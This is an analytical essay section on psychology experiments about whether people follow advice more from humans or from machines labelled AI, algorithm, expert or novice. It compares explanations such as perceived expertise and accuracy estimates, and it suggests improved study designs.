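Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who Is the Expert?*, noticed that earlier studies in which people preferred human to algorithmic advice had often described the human as a physician, an expert or "a very well qualified person". The human was usually another participant in studies where people preferred the algorithm. Hou and Jung set out to produce both preferences by changing only the descriptions.

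The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They answered questions with a number from 0 to 100, such as how many shapes in a picture were green triangles, or how many people in 100 would find one painting more creative than another. They then saw an adviser's suggestion and gave a final answer. The suggestion was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus 6 to 9 points, so the advice was equally uninformative from every adviser. The outcome measure, as in the work of Logg and colleagues, was how far each participant moved towards the advice.

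In the first experiment, the adviser was either an AI or another Mechanical Turk worker, and each was described as having scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. Participants moved 57 per cent of the way towards the AI's suggestions and 45 per cent towards the worker's. In the second, the human advisers were a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine was an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. Participants moved 58 per cent of the way towards the experts' suggestions and 45 per cent towards the algorithm's.

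A third experiment compared six labels. Each participant had one human and one machine adviser and rated both on what Hou and Jung call expert power, the influence that comes from seeming knowledgeable. Scores could range from 3 to 21.

| Adviser | Description | Distance moved | Expert power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | Years of experience | 69% | 17.2 |
| AI | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 61% | 16.5 |
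| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 56% | 15.4 |
| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 51% | 15.5 |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 44% | 12.6 |
| Another worker | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 41% | 14.0 |

Averaged over the labels, machines and humans had about the same influence (56 and 52 per cent). But a researcher who tested only the AI and the worker would have concluded that people prefer machines, and one who tested only the algorithm and the experts would have concluded that they prefer humans.

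Hou and Jung excluded most participants from each experiment, keeping 47 of 120 in the first, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They dropped people who failed attention checks, started too near the end of the scale or moved the slider erratically. They had set these rules in advance, after a pilot showed that only about a third of participants would pass. In the third experiment, the AI's lead over the worker was significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons. With the correction, the only significant differences were between the experts and the other two human labels. The experts were also a group, and people may reasonably give a group's judgment more weight than one person's.

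In the first two experiments, the effect of the label disappeared once Hou and Jung took expert power into account. They conclude that perceived competence determines whom people follow. That is plausible, but participants rated each adviser after accepting or rejecting its suggestions, so some may have inferred its competence from their own behaviour. The finding is also as consistent with people estimating accuracy as with deference, since a competent adviser is likely to be right. Hou and Jung separately measured the authority that comes from an adviser's position. In the first experiment, expert power fully explained the label's effect, but this authority did not. People seem to have followed advisers they thought were competent, which is closer to estimating accuracy than to obeying rank.

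Stated accuracy can also reverse a preference. Hou and Jung cite Bigman and Gray's (2018) experiments on moral decisions, in which people mostly preferred a human to decide. They preferred a computer system, however, when it had a 95 per cent success rate and a doctor had 75 per cent.

### Persuasion without trust

Perceived expertise doesn't explain everything, because people can trust an adviser less without being significantly less persuaded by it. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) gave 196 people two difficult legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea, with an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". In the parole case, an argument for release raised support by about 5 points out of 100, and an argument against lowered it by about 9. The human and the AI did not differ significantly in persuasiveness in either case. But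 people approved less of the AI, by 49 points to 59 in the insanity case and by 54 to 62 in the parole case, where the gap narrowly missed significance.

In a second study, 211 people heard the human and the AI argue opposite sides of one case. The two were again about equally persuasive, and people again trusted the human more. The gap in trust was small for the adviser's performance (3.47 for the human against 3.14 for the AI) and nearly three times as large for the adviser's morals (3.48 against 2.54).

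Aydin and Malle propose that people weigh the content of advice separately from its source. A screener has less chance to do this, because the word "target" comes with no argument and she can check it only against the image. Aydin and Malle's result is more relevant to ratings of trust, which may reflect honesty and conscience as well as accuracy. None of the four explanations covers honesty or conscience.

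### Scoring the explanations

The table covers the soldier slides of Dzindolet and colleagues, the luggage experiments of Madhavan and Wiegmann, the convoy task in *Who's the real expert here?* and the three-phase X-ray experiment of Rieger and colleagues. It is based on the assumption that people who think machines are nearly perfect also think a machine that makes an error is broken.

| Result | Machines are nearly perfect | Estimate for this source | Deference to expertise | Comparison with oneself |
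|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers: students expected fewer errors from the detector than from a fellow student | Right direction, but they expected 14 errors | Fits | Fits | No prediction |
| Soldiers: after use, students rejected the detector more often than the fellow student | Fits | Needs an extra assumption | Fails | Fails |
| Luggage: before use, people rated the machine more reliable, among novices and among experts | Fits | Fits | Fails | No prediction |
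| Luggage: people followed the novice machine more than the novice human | Fits at first, but not after many errors | Fits | Fails | Fits if people rank themselves between the two |
| Luggage: when advice was 70% accurate, people followed the expert human more than the expert machine | Fits, but the novice machine should have suffered too | Needs an extra assumption | Fails | Fails |
| Convoy: people leaned towards the human when expertise was similar | Fails | Fits if they thought programs plan routes badly | Fails | No prediction |
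| X-rays: people trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice | Fails | Fits | Fits | No prediction |
| X-rays: trust in all three fell and recovered alike | Fails | Fits if expectations were close | Fits | No prediction |

The soldier forecasts and the X-ray ranking fit both accuracy estimates and deference to expertise, so they cannot distinguish these two explanations. The luggage ratings cannot distinguish accuracy estimates from a belief in near-perfect machines, because both allow a machine to outrank a human expert. All three explanations predict the direction of the soldier forecasts, and only the number of errors counts against a belief in near-perfect machines.

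Accuracy estimates never fail outright as an explanation, partly because they can take any value. If people prefer the machine for luggage and the human for convoys, one can always say that they thought each was better at its own task. There is some independent evidence that people do think this way. *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele's 2020 review of 118 experiments, describes a field experiment in which chatbots made sales calls for financial services. The chatbots sold about as much as experienced staff when customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot. When customers learned this at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent, and customers called the chatbots less knowledgeable.

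Estimates can even depend on what the advice is. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, AI advice to invest had no significant effect on experts' evaluations. The experts believed that such advice required tacit knowledge, or judgment that is hard to put into words, and that an AI could not use it effectively. They were more willing to accept a different recommendation from the AI, and human advice did not produce the same asymmetry. A belief about machines as a class would not explain why experts would treat two recommendations from the same machine differently. In a luggage task, a screener who reasoned like these experts might accept a scanner's "knife" reports but doubt its "no knife" reports.

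The comparison with oneself explains the results in the table poorly because they are differences between sources. It better explains why people neglect good advice from any source. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, summarises two further experiments by Logg and colleagues in which the preference for algorithms weakened. In one, people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In the other, experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Overrating their own judgment would lead people to rely less on an algorithm even if they thought highly of algorithms.

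The rejection of the soldier detector remains the best evidence for the near-perfection belief, but Chugunova and Sele offer another possible reason for it. Across the experiments they reviewed, people were willing to rely on algorithms for support but reluctant to hand over a decision completely. A student who chose the detector's answers gave up all control over her reward, whereas a screener who hears a scanner's report still makes the decision. If people mind handing over control to a machine more than to a person, the students could have rejected the detector even if they didn't think its errors meant it was broken. An experimenter could test this by paying students half on their own answers and half on the aid's.

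### What does "novice" mean for a machine?

Deference to expertise fails to explain the results in four rows of the table only if participants saw the human and the machine as having similar expertise. Whether they did depends on how they understood the word "novice" when it described a machine.

In the luggage study, "novice" meant newly developed, whereas Spain described a novice radar aid that clearly worked badly. But he also wrote that the US Department of Defense was still considering limited field tests of this aid, while the expert aid was already in use in the Middle East. A participant could therefore distrust Spain's novice aid because it worked badly or because it was unproven.

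People who interpret "novice" differently react differently to the same record. Suppose one participant takes it to mean untested and expects 85 per cent accuracy, but gives that guess only as much weight as ten past trials. Another takes it to mean badly built and expects 65 per cent, with the weight of 50 trials. Both then see three errors in ten trials. The first lowers her estimate to about 78 per cent, and the second raises hers to about 66. An experimenter who averaged the two would see a small fall in trust and might conclude that people forgive novice machines.

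Hou and Jung give other examples of words that change meaning with the source. "Training" and "learning" may suggest different things about a person and an algorithm, and "a group of experts" sounds more impressive than "a group of algorithms". Describing a person and an algorithm in the same words therefore doesn't guarantee that people will see them as equally expert. In their third experiment, the AI scored 2.5 points higher than the worker on expert power, although both were described as having the same good record.

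Spain's quiz showed that participants had read his description, but not how they interpreted it. It would help to ask participants separately how thoroughly they think the system was tested and how well they think it was built.

### Does asking for a forecast create an expectation?

Asking people before the first trial how accurate they expect an adviser to be can itself affect the answer. A student who has never thought about contrast detectors has little to go on except the word "automated" when she must say how many errors one will make in 200 trials. She may rely on a stereotype that would not have influenced her while she was looking at slides.

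In the soldier experiments, the students who made the choices were not asked for a forecast, so being asked could not have influenced them, but they may have begun with no expectation. Spain's participants, by contrast, filled in a trust questionnaire after reading about their system and before the practice trials. They rated the expert system at 4.82 and the novice at 3.64 on a seven-point scale. During the task they continued to trust the expert system more, and reported a target on 58 per cent of its trials, against 52 per cent for the novice. The description may have caused all of this difference, or the questionnaire may have strengthened it by making participants commit to an opinion.

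Asking people afterwards, as Hou and Jung did, is also a problem because they may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have done. A better design would ask a random half of participants for a forecast and let the other half start immediately. If people who made a forecast followed the "machine" 12 percentage points more than the "human" over the first 20 images, and the others followed it only 3 points more, asking for a forecast would have produced most of the gap. If the gap was 12 points in both groups, the forecast probably recorded a belief that people already had.

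### Why would people prefer a novice machine?

The luggage study's results for novice advisers offer some support for the schema. People trusted the novice machine more than the novice human and followed its advice more. Since a novice of either kind has little expertise to defer to, something else about machines seems to have increased people's trust.

The third experiment by Hou and Jung supports this up to a point. Its closest equivalent to a pair of novices is a "person" and a "computer", each picked at random from an earlier experiment. Both were described in the same way, although it is unclear what picking a computer at random from an experiment would mean. Participants moved 44 per cent of the way towards the person and 56 per cent towards the computer. This difference was not significant, but they rated the computer significantly higher on expert power (15.4 against 12.6). Deference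 to expertise cannot explain why they saw more expertise in the computer to begin with, so they must have already held some favourable belief about computers.

That belief falls well short of perfection. A score of 15.4 is an average of about 5 on each seven-point item, and participants moved only a little over halfway to the computer's suggestion. The machine labels also differed less from one another (51 to 61 per cent) than the human labels did (41 to 69 per cent). So the machine's lead among novices may reflect low expectations of an unknown human more than high expectations of a machine. Among experts, the lead can disappear or reverse. Hou and Jung list a 2009 study by Önkal and colleagues in which people preferred a financial expert's advice to a statistical model's, although both supposedly predicted stock prices well.

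An experimenter could test the defenders' argument by telling some participants that the novice human and the novice machine had each judged 80 of 100 bags correctly, and giving other participants no scores. If only the participants without scores favoured the machine, they were using the label to guess at accuracy. If those given scores favoured it too, they had some reason besides accuracy to favour machines, or did not believe the scores.

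The experimenter could test how accurate participants expected the machine to be by making its first report a false alarm on a plainly empty bag. A screener who expects 85 per cent accuracy should overrule the alarm. Only a screener who thinks that even a novice machine almost never errs should doubt what she sees and stop the bag.
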